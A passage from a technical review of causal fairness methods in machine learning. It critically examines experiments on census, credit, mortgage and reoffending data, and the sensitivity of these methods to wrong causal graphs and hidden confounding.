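Chikahara and colleagues' own penalty, on the probability of individual unfairness, gave 75.2% accuracy with both the neural network and logistic regression. That is also the share of low incomes in Adult once records with missing values are removed, so both models probably predict a low income for almost everyone, which keeps the penalty low. The upper bound on individual unfairness mostly reflects how many people a model predicts will have a high income. This weakens Chikahara and colleagues' case for doubting the average-effect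 constraint, which relies on the high bound under that constraint.

Deletion reached only 74.7% accuracy. The blocked paths continue through education and work, so deleting every feature on them leaves just age and nationality. With logistic regression, Chikahara and colleagues find deletion significantly less accurate than their penalty, but they report its error as 26.6% in one table and its accuracy as 74.4%, an error of 25.6%, in another. At the lower figure, the margins of error for deletion and the penalty would overlap.

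Chiappa's correction method keeps more information about individuals, but its accuracy also fell, from 81.2% to 73.4%, as the penalty on differences between men's and women's hidden variables increased. Chiappa takes the accuracy of a fair model to be about 78%, because the distributions for men and women look similar on a plot at that setting. This is a judgement by eye, so a stricter reader of the same plots could choose a setting with an accuracy below 76%.

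Zhang, Wu and Wu altered the recorded incomes before training. They also let an algorithm infer the graph from the data, after reducing every feature to two values. A support vector machine trained on the altered records was 80.5% accurate, and both effects in its predictions stayed below their threshold of 0.05. They compared this with an older method that changes the other features until they no longer reveal sex. That method brought the mediated effect down to 0.050 in the training data, but the effect was back to 0.167 in the predictions of a model trained on that data.

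However, they report 65,123 records, which is exactly the 48,842 in the full Adult dataset plus the 16,281 in its standard test file. They may have included the test file twice, in which case some people would have been in both the training and test portions.

Di Stefano and colleagues target only the direct effect, but they leave marital status out of the inputs. Sex's influence through marriage then counts as direct, so the influence they block is closer to what the other studies block than it appears in the table. Boosted trees lost two percentage points of accuracy as the parity gap fell from 0.10 to 0.06. Logistic regression lost one point, from 82% to 81%, and its gap fell only from 0.09 to 0.07.

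The Adult dataset contains 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives. Men and women in the 1994 population were married in nearly equal numbers, so most of this difference must come from how the compilers selected the records. The large effect mediated by marital status that these studies remove is therefore partly an artefact of the sample, and a graph with an arrow from sex to marital status wrongly represents this artefact as an influence of sex.

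### Why German Credit settles very little

On German Credit, Chiappa found the same accuracy, 76.0%, with no correction and at every penalty weight. Chikahara and colleagues found that the average-effect constraint lowered accuracy by three percentage points, the individual penalty by six, and deletion by eight, to 73.0%.

Chikahara and colleagues tested on 100 people, too few to establish these differences. Each percentage point of accuracy is one applicant, and an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points. For logistic regression, their intervals put the error between 15% and 29% without a constraint and between 18% and 32% with the individual penalty. They acknowledge that the methods do not differ significantly on this dataset.

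A more basic problem is that the public version of the German credit data mislabels several features, which makes the results on sex hard to interpret. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, found the errors by going back to the original German documentation. One category of the variable that researchers use to identify women also contains single men, and single women are in a category labelled as male, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from these records. A method meant to remove the effect of sex therefore removes the effect of a mixture of sex and marital status.

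Grömping also notes that the compilers included a much higher proportion of bad risks than the bank had. The 70% baseline therefore reflects the sampling, and an accuracy of 76% or 81% is weak evidence of how a model would perform on the bank's real applicants.

### Reoffending in the COMPAS data

Most experiments on COMPAS allow the path from race through prior convictions and block the direct path. This lowers accuracy modestly. In Nabi and Shpitser's experiment, accuracy fell by 1.4 points when they limited the direct effect of race and by 3.8 when they dropped race from the model. The larger drop is surprising because the direct effect of race was small to begin with. They give no margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

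Edström and colleagues calculate margins of error from 1,000 resampled datasets. They block the direct effects of race, sex and age together and allow the paths through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The next table shows averages for four of their models. Its last two columns give the influence remaining along blocked paths and the distortion of allowed ones, both in log-odds.

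| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Blocked influence left | Distortion of allowed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty on blocked paths only | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Equal penalties on blocked and allowed paths | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Protected attributes fixed at typical values | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

As intended, the second penalty cuts the distortion of the allowed features from 0.38 to 0.05, with no loss of accuracy. All the constrained models lose about six points of AUROC, more than one would expect from their accuracy. Age probably accounts for much of this loss, since younger defendants reoffend more often and these models are allowed to use age only through its influence on the criminal record.

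The remaining influence of 0.06 somewhat understates how much race and sex still affect the predictions. Both take only two values in the data, but the penalty acts on derivatives, which measure the slope at each of those values. A network's output can be flat at both values and still rise between them. When Edström and colleagues switched each person's recorded race and recomputed the prediction, it moved by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.29 in the unconstrained model. For sex, the figures were 0.11 and 0.38. More than a quarter of each effect remained, although the derivatives were only 0.02 and 0.01. Edström and colleagues recommend penalising the difference between the two predictions directly if that is what the user cares about.

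Removing the mediated effect of race reduces predictive performance the most. Plečko and Bareinboim put the excess loss at about 12% of AUROC, compared with 6% for the spurious effect and almost nothing for the direct effect. In their hypothetical example, a ProPublica team that has to present a fair predictor in court proposes one that removes the direct and spurious effects but keeps the mediated one.

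Whether that compromise is fair depends on the criminal record. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that uses causal graphs to describe unfairness, points out that police attention varies between neighbourhoods, which affects both prior arrests and the new arrests used as labels. The allowed path may therefore carry some of the unfairness that was supposed to run only through the blocked one. The survey adds that a path can be only partly fair, which a list of blocked and allowed paths can't express.

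Studies of the COMPAS scores themselves disagree about how race is linked to the scores. Nabi and Shpitser approximated the commercial tool with their own model and estimated that being African-American rather than white directly multiplied the odds of a high-risk score by 2.1. They called the tool severely discriminatory. But they lacked many of its inputs, such as family history, and their estimate counts any effect of race through those inputs as direct. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead finds the racial bias on a spurious path, where common causes link race to the score.

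The same work finds no direct path from sex to the score, and suggests that its absence may be a problem. Other researchers have argued that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Letting sex affect the score directly could correct this error, but Edström and colleagues treat that direct effect as one of the effects to remove.

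The COMPAS labels are also flawed. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. At the correct rate, always predicting "will not reoffend" would be right about 64% of the time, and the models would need retraining on corrected data to show how much they improve on that. *Fair Inference for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) warns against reading too much into results on these data, including its own.

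### Why the figures do not rank the methods

The accuracy column does not show which method is best, because the studies did not run the same test. On the Adult dataset, Chiappa trained on 32,561 people and tested on 16,281, Chikahara and colleagues trained on 34,001 and tested on 10,870, and Zhang, Wu and Wu used five-fold cross-validation. The inputs also differed. Chiappa left out capital gains and losses to match earlier work, and found that including them would have raised accuracy from 82.7% to 84.7%, a difference as large as the drop caused by the average-effect constraint.

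The effects are also measured on different scales. Readers cannot tell whether an odds ratio of 1.05 is a larger effect than a difference in probability of 0.041 unless they know the underlying rates, and a parity gap of 0.06 may come entirely from allowed influence. Accuracy is a crude measure for Adult, because a model can rank people usefully and still predict a low income for nearly all of them. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy would distinguish such a model from one that has learned nothing.

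The most serious problem is that each study checks its model with the causal graph it used for training, and often with the same estimator. If sex and marital status have an unmeasured common cause, the same error affects both the training and the check. An estimated effect near zero then shows that the optimisation worked, but not that it removed the influence.

Nabi and Shpitser demonstrate a similar failure in a simulation where the true direct effect was known to be about 3. They deliberately used a wrong formula for the outcome and constrained the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The constraint held according to the estimator used in training, but a more robust estimator that did not rely on that formula gave an effect of 3.07, so the training had not reduced the effect at all. On real data, a second estimator can detect this kind of error, but not a missing common cause.

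### What newer datasets offer

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) introduced datasets to replace Adult in *Retiring Adult*. They criticised Adult's income threshold, which in 1994 was at about the 76th percentile overall but close to the 90th for women. The choice of threshold can change how unfair a model appears. The new datasets draw on the American Community Survey, cover every US state over several years and let the user choose the threshold. The income task for 2018 alone has about 1.7 million records.

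With so many records, researchers could measure a loss of one or two points precisely and test whether a model trained in one state stays fair in another. They would still have to assume a causal graph. A simulated dataset has a known graph but may not resemble real applicants, so a convincing test of a new method needs both real and simulated data.

### Methods that remove every effect

Some widely cited results come from removing all influence of the protected attributes, so they should not be ranked with results from removing influence along chosen paths. The best-known example uses the Law School data, a survey of students at 163 American law schools. In their 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues used these data to predict first-year grades. A model using race, sex, earlier grades and admission-test scores had a root mean squared error of 0.873, which rose to 0.894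 without race and sex. Two predictors that blocked every path from race and sex had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% above the full model. The survey covers only admitted students, so it cannot be used to measure how the same method would affect the pool of applicants.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, also remove the attribute's total effect, but without asking the user for a causal graph. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on synthetic data:

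1. Generate a random set of structural equations in which a two-valued protected attribute influences other features and the outcome.
2. Produce a biased dataset from these equations.
3. Delete the attribute's outgoing arrows and generate the outcomes again, keeping everything else the same.
4. Train the transformer to predict the second set of outcomes from the biased data.

Robertson and colleagues train their model using about 1.5 million sets of equations, which takes three days on one graphics card. A user can then supply a real dataset, mark the protected attribute and receive predictions with no further training. They report that the model removes the protected attribute's causal effects and predicts well in both constructed and real-world cases.

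This saves the user from choosing a graph, but the choice still has to be made. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that different graphs can produce identical data, so when the data fit more than one graph, FairPFN's answer depends on which kinds of equations its designers made common in the synthetic data. Those equations also assume that nothing causes the protected attribute, which would be wrong for the bank whose older customers are mostly men because of how it once advertised. The fire department could not use FairPFN to block the path through number of children while allowing the one through strength, because the training target excludes both.

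## What do experiments on credit and lending data show?

Few experiments on lending data remove a mediated effect. Most remove only the direct effect, measure a gap without training a fair model, or penalise some other difference between groups. According to *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a 2025 review by Alves and colleagues of 414 articles on credit scoring found that none had applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data. That claim is too strong if taken literally, because Chiappa tested a path-specific version on German Credit, and Di Stefano and colleagues used data on Experian's customers to test a criterion they call counterfactual fairness. The claim is more plausible for the strict criterion, which blocks every path.

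### The Experian experiment

Di Stefano and colleagues used private records of 71,809 customers, with 58 features based on current-account transactions. Their models predict the probability that a customer will not default. The protected attribute is age, split at 50. Lenders usually approve only people who are very unlikely to default, so a customer counts as approved if the predicted probability is above 0.85. The performance measure is precision, the share of approved customers who did not default.

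| Model | Precision, before → after | Defaults per 1,000 approved | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.96 → 0.89 | 40 → 110 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.85 | 140 → 150 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

With boosted trees, the penalty removed two-thirds of the gap, but the default rate among approved customers nearly tripled. If a default costs the lender half the loan, each repaid loan must earn about 2.1% of its value to cover the defaults without the penalty, and about 6.2% with it.

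The lender's true loss could be quite different, because Di Stefano and colleagues do not report how many customers each model approved. If the penalty moved more people above 0.85, precision would fall and the gap might narrow just because the lender had become less selective. A lender that approved everyone would have no gap, and its precision would equal the share of all customers who repay. That share is probably no higher than 0.86, since otherwise the logistic regression would do worse than approving people at random. The penalised trees' precision of 0.89 is not far above 0.86. A better comparison would approve the same number of customers with each model and count the extra defaults.

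The figures also seem to compare no penalty with the heaviest one tested, which gives the prediction loss only 2.5% of the total weight. A lighter penalty might have preserved more precision.

Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that the logistic regression hardly changed because it is too simple to reconstruct the direct effect of age from the other features. One reason to doubt this is that they estimate the propensity score, the probability that a customer belongs to a given age group, with another logistic regression on the same features. A logistic credit model can therefore use whatever information about age that score contains. The logistic model may instead have approved nearly everyone, which would explain both its low precision and its small gap.

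The penalty targets only the direct effect of age, so blocking a mediator did not cause the drop from 0.96 to 0.89.

### Blocking the mediators in credit-card data

In an appendix, Plečko and Bareinboim remove a mediated effect using data on credit-card customers in Taiwan. They date the data to 2018, which cannot be right because the source they cite is from 2016. They predict who will default on a payment, with sex as the protected attribute and age as a confounder. The mediators are marital status, education, employment and financial history. As in their census analysis, they train eight networks, one for each combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects.

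The eight networks form two groups, four that keep the indirect effect and four that remove it, and the networks within each group are statistically indistinguishable. Removing the indirect effect lowers AUROC by about 5% and narrows the gap in predicted default between women and men by about 1.5 percentage points. Removing the direct and spurious effects changed little because they were already close to zero.

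Losing 5% of AUROC to close a gap of 1.5 points is a poor exchange, and the method probably accounts for much of it. Suppose half the customers are women, and the model's prediction is c · M, where M is a financial-history score with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex. The average man and the average woman differ by only 0.1 in M, so the mediated effect is 0.1c. The bank can remove it in two ways:

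- **Correct M for sex.** This raises the mean squared error by 0.1² · c² / 4 = 0.0025c².
- **Constrain the scoring function.** By the formula for the closed-form correction, the error rises by Θ² / E[κ²]. Here Θ is 0.1c and E[κ²] is about 0.02, so the increase is about 0.5c².

The second method loses 200 times as much accuracy. Halving the difference in M between women and men would not reduce this loss, because Θ² and E[κ²] would both fall to about a quarter of their values. However small the difference in M is, the function has to stop rising with M in one group to bring the mediated effect to exactly zero. The loss therefore depends mainly on how well the mediator predicts default, and financial history predicts it well. A bank with a small mediated effect can avoid most of this loss by correcting the mediator or by tolerating a small nonzero effect.

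In the paper's scenario, the bank consults a regulatory adviser and keeps the unconstrained model, reasoning that the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of using a record of late payments but a poor one of using marital status, which is itself a protected characteristic under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Separate penalties for the two mediators would have let the bank keep using late payments while blocking the effect of marital status.

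### How much of a mortgage gap is mediated?

Rajamanickam measures how much race influences mortgage decisions, using public records that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The data cover 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points.

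Rajamanickam estimates interventional effects with a doubly robust method, on a sample of 30,000 applications:

| Effect of race on denial | Percentage points | 95% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | Not given | 100% |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 23% |
| Mediated | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 | 77% |
| – through debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | Not given | 31% |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | Not given | 20% |
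| – through income | 1.4 | Not given | 18% |
| – through loan-to-value ratio | 0.7 | Not given | 8% |

The 77% figure is imprecise, since the interval for the direct effect runs from about 1% to 46% of the total. The figures for the four mediators are even rougher, because Rajamanickam multiplies the regression coefficients along each path and then scales the results to add up to 6.1.

The credit scores are a bigger problem, because the public HMDA data do not contain any. Rajamanickam infers them from the interest rate if the lender made the loan, and from the lender's stated reason for denial if it did not. The mediator is therefore partly computed from the decision it is supposed to explain. If a lender turns down a Black applicant with a good credit score and cites credit history, the imputation assigns that applicant a low score, and the analysis then attributes the denial to the score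 instead of race. If a lender charges a Black borrower a higher rate than a white borrower with the same score, the two borrowers' imputed scores will differ.

Rajamanickam expects the imputation to make the mediated effect look smaller than it is, as random measurement error often does. But these errors depend on the lender's decision, so they could also make it look larger. If all 1.6 points attributed to credit scores were part of the direct effect, the mediated share would fall to about 57%. That is still more than half, so the broad finding may hold, but the public data are not enough to determine how large the direct effect is.

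The study trains only a classifier that predicts denials, not a fair model. It uses the classifier for a comparison with SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs. SHAP attributes only 0.8 points of the gap to race, less than half the estimated direct effect.

If the split is roughly right, a lender that trained a model on these decisions and removed only the direct effect would keep most of the gap. To remove the rest, it would have to change how it treats debt, income and deposit size, which are the features it can most easily defend. HMDA records end with the lender's decision, so they cannot show how many more borrowers would default after such a change.

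### Penalties on explanations

Some recent work adds new kinds of fairness penalty to mortgage models. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, want a model to rely on the same features for similar applicants from different groups. Their penalty works as follows:

1. Match each applicant with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label. Similarity depends on a chosen list of financial features, such as income and debt.
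2. Divide each person's score among the inputs using integrated gradients. This method moves gradually from an average applicant to the real one and adds up how much each feature changes the score on the way.
3. Scale the two sets of contributions to the same length and measure the distance between them, from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite).
4. Add the average squared distance to the training loss, along with a penalty on differences in error rates.

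This penalty does not apply to influence that runs through the listed features. A woman with a low income is matched with a man whose income is equally low, so the comparison does not capture any effect her sex had in lowering her income. The penalty may reduce the weight on unlisted features, because matched applicants can differ in them, but it does so whether or not the protected attribute caused the difference. Popoola and Sheppard use no causal graph and leave the connection with path-specific effects to future work.

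On HMDA applications from 2024, with race as the protected attribute, the average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.16 according to the paper's results table, although the text gives 0.26. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases that the model finds, fell from 0.989 to 0.968.

These results need checking. The unconstrained model's AUROC of 0.998 is unusually high for mortgage decisions, so one of the inputs may reveal the outcome. The table also lists an average AUROC of 0.995 for the penalised model over five test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.078. A standard deviation that large is impossible with this average, because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

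A result on German Credit points to a weakness in the explanation penalty. With this penalty but no penalty on error rates, the gap in error rates was exactly zero and the F1 score was 0.8235. A model that labels every applicant a good risk would get the same two figures, because 70% of the applicants are good risks and 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235. The penalised model had therefore probably stopped distinguishing between applicants. Popoola and Sheppard instead take the result as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes.

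### Penalties on effort

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, look at what rejected applicants would have to do to get a loan. They define effort as the smallest weighted change in an applicant's features that would lead to approval. For a logistic regression with no limits on the changes, it is

effort = (t − z) / ‖W^(−1/2) w‖

where z is the applicant's score in log-odds, t is the approval threshold, w contains the model's weights and W sets how hard each feature is to change. The penalty is the absolute difference between the average effort of rejected women and that of rejected men.

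A causal version also accounts for the consequences of an applicant's actions. For example, someone who borrows less also lowers their loan-to-value ratio. This version uses a causal graph that an algorithm inferred from the data, but it holds the applicant's sex fixed and does not use the effect of sex on income or debt. The penalty therefore does not target mediated influence. The effort gap may widen if sex lowers women's incomes, but it may also widen if rejected women and men differ for any other reason.

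Fang and colleagues obtained real credit scores and repayment records by linking HMDA records to loans held by Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages. The linked data contain 9,195 loans from 2018 with the borrower's sex recorded. About 93% of both women and men avoided default. Everyone in the data had received a loan, so the "rejected applicants" are borrowers the model would have turned down.

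The simpler penalty reduced the effort gap by about 60% at the largest weight, with little change in accuracy. The causal version reduced it by more than 90% even at the smallest positive weight, but lowered AUROC.

The gap between averages can shrink without the two groups becoming much more alike, for example if everyone's effort falls proportionally. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, does not depend on the units of effort. At the smallest weight of the causal penalty, it fell from 0.126 to 0.108, or about 14%, far less than the 90% fall in the gap between averages. It also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.095 in the unpenalised model.

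The model can also close the gap by rejecting more women. Suppose two rejected women need efforts of 4 and 6, an average of 5, while rejected men need 4 on average. If the model also rejects a woman who needs an effort of only 2, the women's average falls to 4 and the gap disappears. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may make the model reject marginal applicants it would otherwise have approved.

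They also argue that equal approval rates do not ensure equal effort. This may well be true, but their test is weak because approval rates were already nearly equal without the constraint, so it had almost nothing to change. The model trained for equal approval rates matches the unconstrained model to three decimal places on AUROC, accuracy and F1 score.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested the same idea on five datasets, including German Credit and the Taiwanese card data. They used no causal graph and changed only the training data, by reweighting or resampling it. Fairer predictions did not reliably narrow the effort gap. Reweighting tended to widen it, while resampling records near the decision boundary tended to narrow it.

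In their results, the effort gap between groups depended significantly on which algorithm searched for the easiest change, but not on the type of predictive model. An algorithm that can only recommend the profile of a real approved customer suggests larger changes to members of groups with few such customers. A lender could therefore find an effort gap that comes partly from its search algorithm.

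### What fairness costs in profit

A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so accuracy is a poor guide to the financial cost of fairness. In 2022, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann made an early comparison of non-causal fairness methods by profit. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, profits and access to credit differed markedly between definitions of fairness. Rajamanickam reports that the comparison favoured equal error rates across groups as the criterion for credit scoring. Neither finding shows how much profit a lender would lose by blocking a mediator, because a model can equalise error rates while sex still has its full influence on predictions through savings.

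Besides interest revenue, Fang and colleagues report three other financial measures for their effort penalties. Expected loss is the average amount that the lender should expect to lose to defaults. Unexpected loss reflects the capital it needs to survive a very bad year. The risk-adjusted return is

(interest revenue − expected loss) / unexpected loss.

Under the simpler penalty, interest revenue fell while both kinds of loss stayed roughly stable, so the return declined modestly. Under the causal version, revenue stayed roughly the same but both kinds of loss rose, which also lowered the return. The return remained positive in every case.

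However, these losses are calculated from the model's own predicted default probabilities, not from actual defaults, so a penalty that changes the predictions will change the reported losses even if the lender approves the same people. The predictions also seem far too pessimistic. The unconstrained model is wrong about 28% of the time, but only 7% of borrowers defaulted. Even if it missed every defaulter, at least 21% of all borrowers repaid loans that it would have rejected.

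The linked mortgage data could support a better test that also covers mediated effects. A researcher could train one model without constraints and another that blocks, for example, the path from sex through income. Each model would approve the same number of borrowers, and the researcher would add up the interest earned and the money lost on each model's loans. The result would apply only to people whom past lenders had accepted, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

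## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or incomplete?

All the methods described so far assume that the causal graph is correct. If it is wrong, training can reduce the estimated effect to zero while leaving the real effect in place, or remove an influence that the bank meant to keep. How the error changes the trained model depends on whether an arrow is missing, an arrow is reversed, a mediator is absent from the data, or two variables have an unrecorded common cause.

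### Missing and reversed arrows

If the causal graph omits an arrow, the analysis misses the influence that runs along it. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 loan applicants and estimated what share of decisions would change if gender changed along forbidden paths only. In a version with direct discrimination against women, the estimate was 43% with the correct graph but 1.2% when they left out the arrow from gender to the decision. Adding an unnecessary arrow gave 44.5%.

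The drop to 1.2% follows almost by definition, because a graph without an arrow sets the effect along it to zero. The sizes of the figures are doubtful. Another version of the simulation penalises applicants over 55. Gender does not influence age in its equations, yet Kareem and Çeliktaş report that gender changes 38.6% of decisions. Still, it is usually safer to include a doubtful arrow than to omit it, since the data can show that its influence is weak. The exception is an arrow that turns a mediator into a recanting witness, because the data then no longer determine the effect.

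Reversing an arrow can move influence from an allowed path to a blocked one. Suppose 70% of men and 40% of women work in well-paid occupations. People in those occupations have 10,000 more in savings, and men have 1,000 more than women in the same occupation. Men therefore have 4,000 more on average. At 5 points per 1,000, that difference is worth 20 points. The bank allows paths that begin sex → occupation and blocks paths that begin sex → savings.

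If occupation influences savings, the blocked effect is 5 points, and the other 15 come through occupation. If savings influence occupation, for example by paying for training, the blocked effect is the full 20 points. Both graphs fit the records equally well. A bank that chooses the wrong one either removes 15 points that it meant to allow or keeps 15 that it meant to block.

### A mediator missing from the data

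When the graph omits a mediator, the effect that runs through it is counted as direct. In the savings example, loan officers seemed to give men 10 points for being men. Suppose they were actually rewarding long credit histories, which were more common among men and which the bank did not record. Then none of the 10 points was a direct effect of sex, but a penalty on the direct effect would remove them all, even if the bank considers credit history a legitimate basis for lending.

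Deleting sex from the inputs shifts four of the points due to the missing mediator onto savings, as calculated earlier. A penalty on the savings path would then count them as mediated.

The same problem affects Rajamanickam's estimate that race directly raises mortgage denials by 1.9 percentage points, which the study calls a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. Rajamanickam lists inherited wealth among the unrecorded influences on lenders' decisions. If race influences inherited wealth, that wealth is a missing mediator, and the 1.9 points include its effect. The study also treats neighbourhood characteristics as background that precedes race, although Black applicants live in areas where the minority share is 30.5 points higher. Rajamanickam concedes that reclassifying neighbourhood as a mediator would lower the direct effect and raise the mediated one.

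### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause of a mediator and the outcome distorts the estimated effect on the label. Suppose being a man improves repayment only by raising savings. Men hold 4,000 more, and each 1,000 adds 5 points to a repayment index, so the true mediated effect is 20 points. The bank does not record whether people have irregular incomes (H). Such people save more as a buffer but repay less reliably:

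M = 5 + 4A + H + e

Y = 5M − 10H + u

Here A is 1 for men, M is savings in thousands, and H, e and u are independent normal variables with mean zero. H and e have the same variance, so among people of the same sex, on average half of any savings above the mean is due to H. Each extra 1,000 in savings adds 5 points to Y but predicts a difference in H that lowers Y by 5 points. The two cancel, so a regression of Y on A and M gives 25 + 20A.

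The estimated mediated effect is zero and the estimated direct effect is 20 points, but the true values are the reverse. If the bank blocks the path through savings and allows the direct path, the penalty is zero and the whole gap stays. If it blocks the direct path and allows the path through savings, it removes 20 points that it meant to keep.

A penalty on the score's own effects avoids this error, since the fitted formula does not use savings. But the penalty cannot show that the 20 points for being a man stand in for the influence of savings.

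Such a penalty can also fail outright if the attribute and the mediator have a hidden common cause. Suppose the bank's branch in a wealthy district attracted mostly women, and the bank did not record where customers joined.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who joined at the wealthy branch | 75% | 25% |
| Average savings, wealthy branch | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| Average savings, other branch | 3,000 | 7,000 |
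| Average savings, all customers | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The bank sees no difference in average savings, so it estimates a mediated effect of zero whatever weight its model gives to savings. The penalty therefore has no effect on training, and the parity gap is also zero. But women at each branch hold 4,000 less than they would as men, and they lose 20 points as a result. Raising λ or applying a better estimator to the same records would not help. The bank would have to find out which branch each customer joined.

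### The mortgage study's identification argument

Rajamanickam claims that interventional effects can be computed even when hidden factors influence both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. The stated assumptions are that, among applicants with the same background C, no hidden factor links race to the decision or to the mediators, and that both races occur at every value of C. The proof then equates three quantities:

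E[Y(a, m) | C] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, C] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, C]

The first equality follows from the assumptions, but the second does not. The middle term is the denial rate if everyone of race a were given the finances m, while the last term is the denial rate among people of race a who actually have those finances. The two are generally equal only if nothing hidden influences both finances and decisions, an assumption the study claims to avoid.

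In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, half the loan applicants of each race have irregular incomes, which the records omit. Lenders deny 40% of applicants with irregular incomes and 10% of the others, regardless of race or debt. Everyone with an irregular income has high debt. Among applicants with regular incomes, half of the Black applicants and none of the white applicants have high debt.

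| | Share with high debt | Denied, high debt | Denied, low debt | Denied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Black applicants | 75% | 30% | 10% | 25% |

All the study's assumptions hold, and neither race nor debt affects anyone's chance of denial. But the study's formula gives a mediated effect of (0.75 − 0.50) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.05 and a direct effect of 0.50 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.05. A lender that trusted these figures would penalise a path that has no effect on denial.

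The proof that the direct effect is a lower bound also fails, because it places applicants' own mediator values below the random draws they are compared with, then treats them as higher.

Rajamanickam's sensitivity analysis covers only the direct effect. To explain that effect away, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.68 with both race and denial. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.1 would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero. The split between 1.9 direct and 6.1 mediated points also depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both finances and decisions, which the analysis does not test. Without that assumption, the split only describes how the denial gap is associated with recorded differences in finances.

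### How much confounding would it take?

Since the data cannot reveal the strength of a hidden common cause, analysts can try a range of strengths and see how far the conclusion changes. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, do this for a model that predicts law students' grades:

1. Fit a model in which race influences earlier grades and admission-test scores, earlier grades influence test scores, and the background factors behind the two are independent.
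2. Train a counterfactually fair predictor on the estimated background factors.
3. Fit a second model in which those factors have a chosen correlation, as they would if something hidden affected both.
4. Use the second model to work out each student's grades and test scores under a different race, and feed these to the predictor.
5. Report the mean squared difference between the original and new predictions.

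Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then grew slowly until about 0.9. It stayed below that of two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. A survey of British health-service staff gave a similar pattern. But the comparison with ordinary models used different measures. Kilbertus and colleagues tested the fair predictor by changing race, and judged the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's.

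Kilbertus and colleagues also tested a fairly harmless kind of confounding. A hidden cause of grades and test scores changes how much of race's influence on test scores runs through grades, but not the total influence. In a purely linear model, the predictor would therefore stay exactly fair however strong the confounding. A bank that blocks one of two linked mediators and allows the other is more vulnerable, because it needs to know how much of the influence runs through each. Kilbertus and colleagues outline a path-specific version of their procedure but do not test it.

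Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, account during training for possible hidden causes that link the attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the recorded background. For an attribute with two values, the analyst chooses a number Γ, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden cause could change the odds of belonging to a group. In the branch example, the odds that a customer is a woman are 1 to 1 overall and 3 to 1 at the wealthy branch, so Γ would have to be at least 3. Training then minimises the prediction loss while keeping the largest effect in either direction that is compatible with Γ below a limit.

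The table gives their bounds on the effects in simulated data with a hidden common cause of the attribute and the outcome.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constrained, assuming no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constrained, allowing for hidden causes | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The ordinary constraint achieved most of the reduction in the indirect effect. The extra protection made more difference to the direct effect, though the ordinary model's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five runs. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders. Their model gave white and non-white offenders sentences of similar length, but nobody knows the true effects in those data.

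Protecting against strong confounding sacrifices much of the mediator's predictive value, because limiting an uncertain mediated effect requires making the score depend less on the mediator. Suppose sex might lower the share of women with stable jobs by up to 50 percentage points. If the tolerance for the mediated effect on the score is 0.01, a stable job could add at most 0.02 to the score, compared with 0.4 in the lender's original model.

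A sensitivity analysis also covers only the errors the analyst thinks to vary. Kareem and Çeliktaş found that changing sex along the direct path altered 20.4% of decisions on German Credit, and that the lower confidence limit was at least 17.2% at every strength of confounding they tried. But the dataset does not reliably record which applicants were women, and simulating confounding would not reveal that error.

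### Penalties on bounds and training on several graphs

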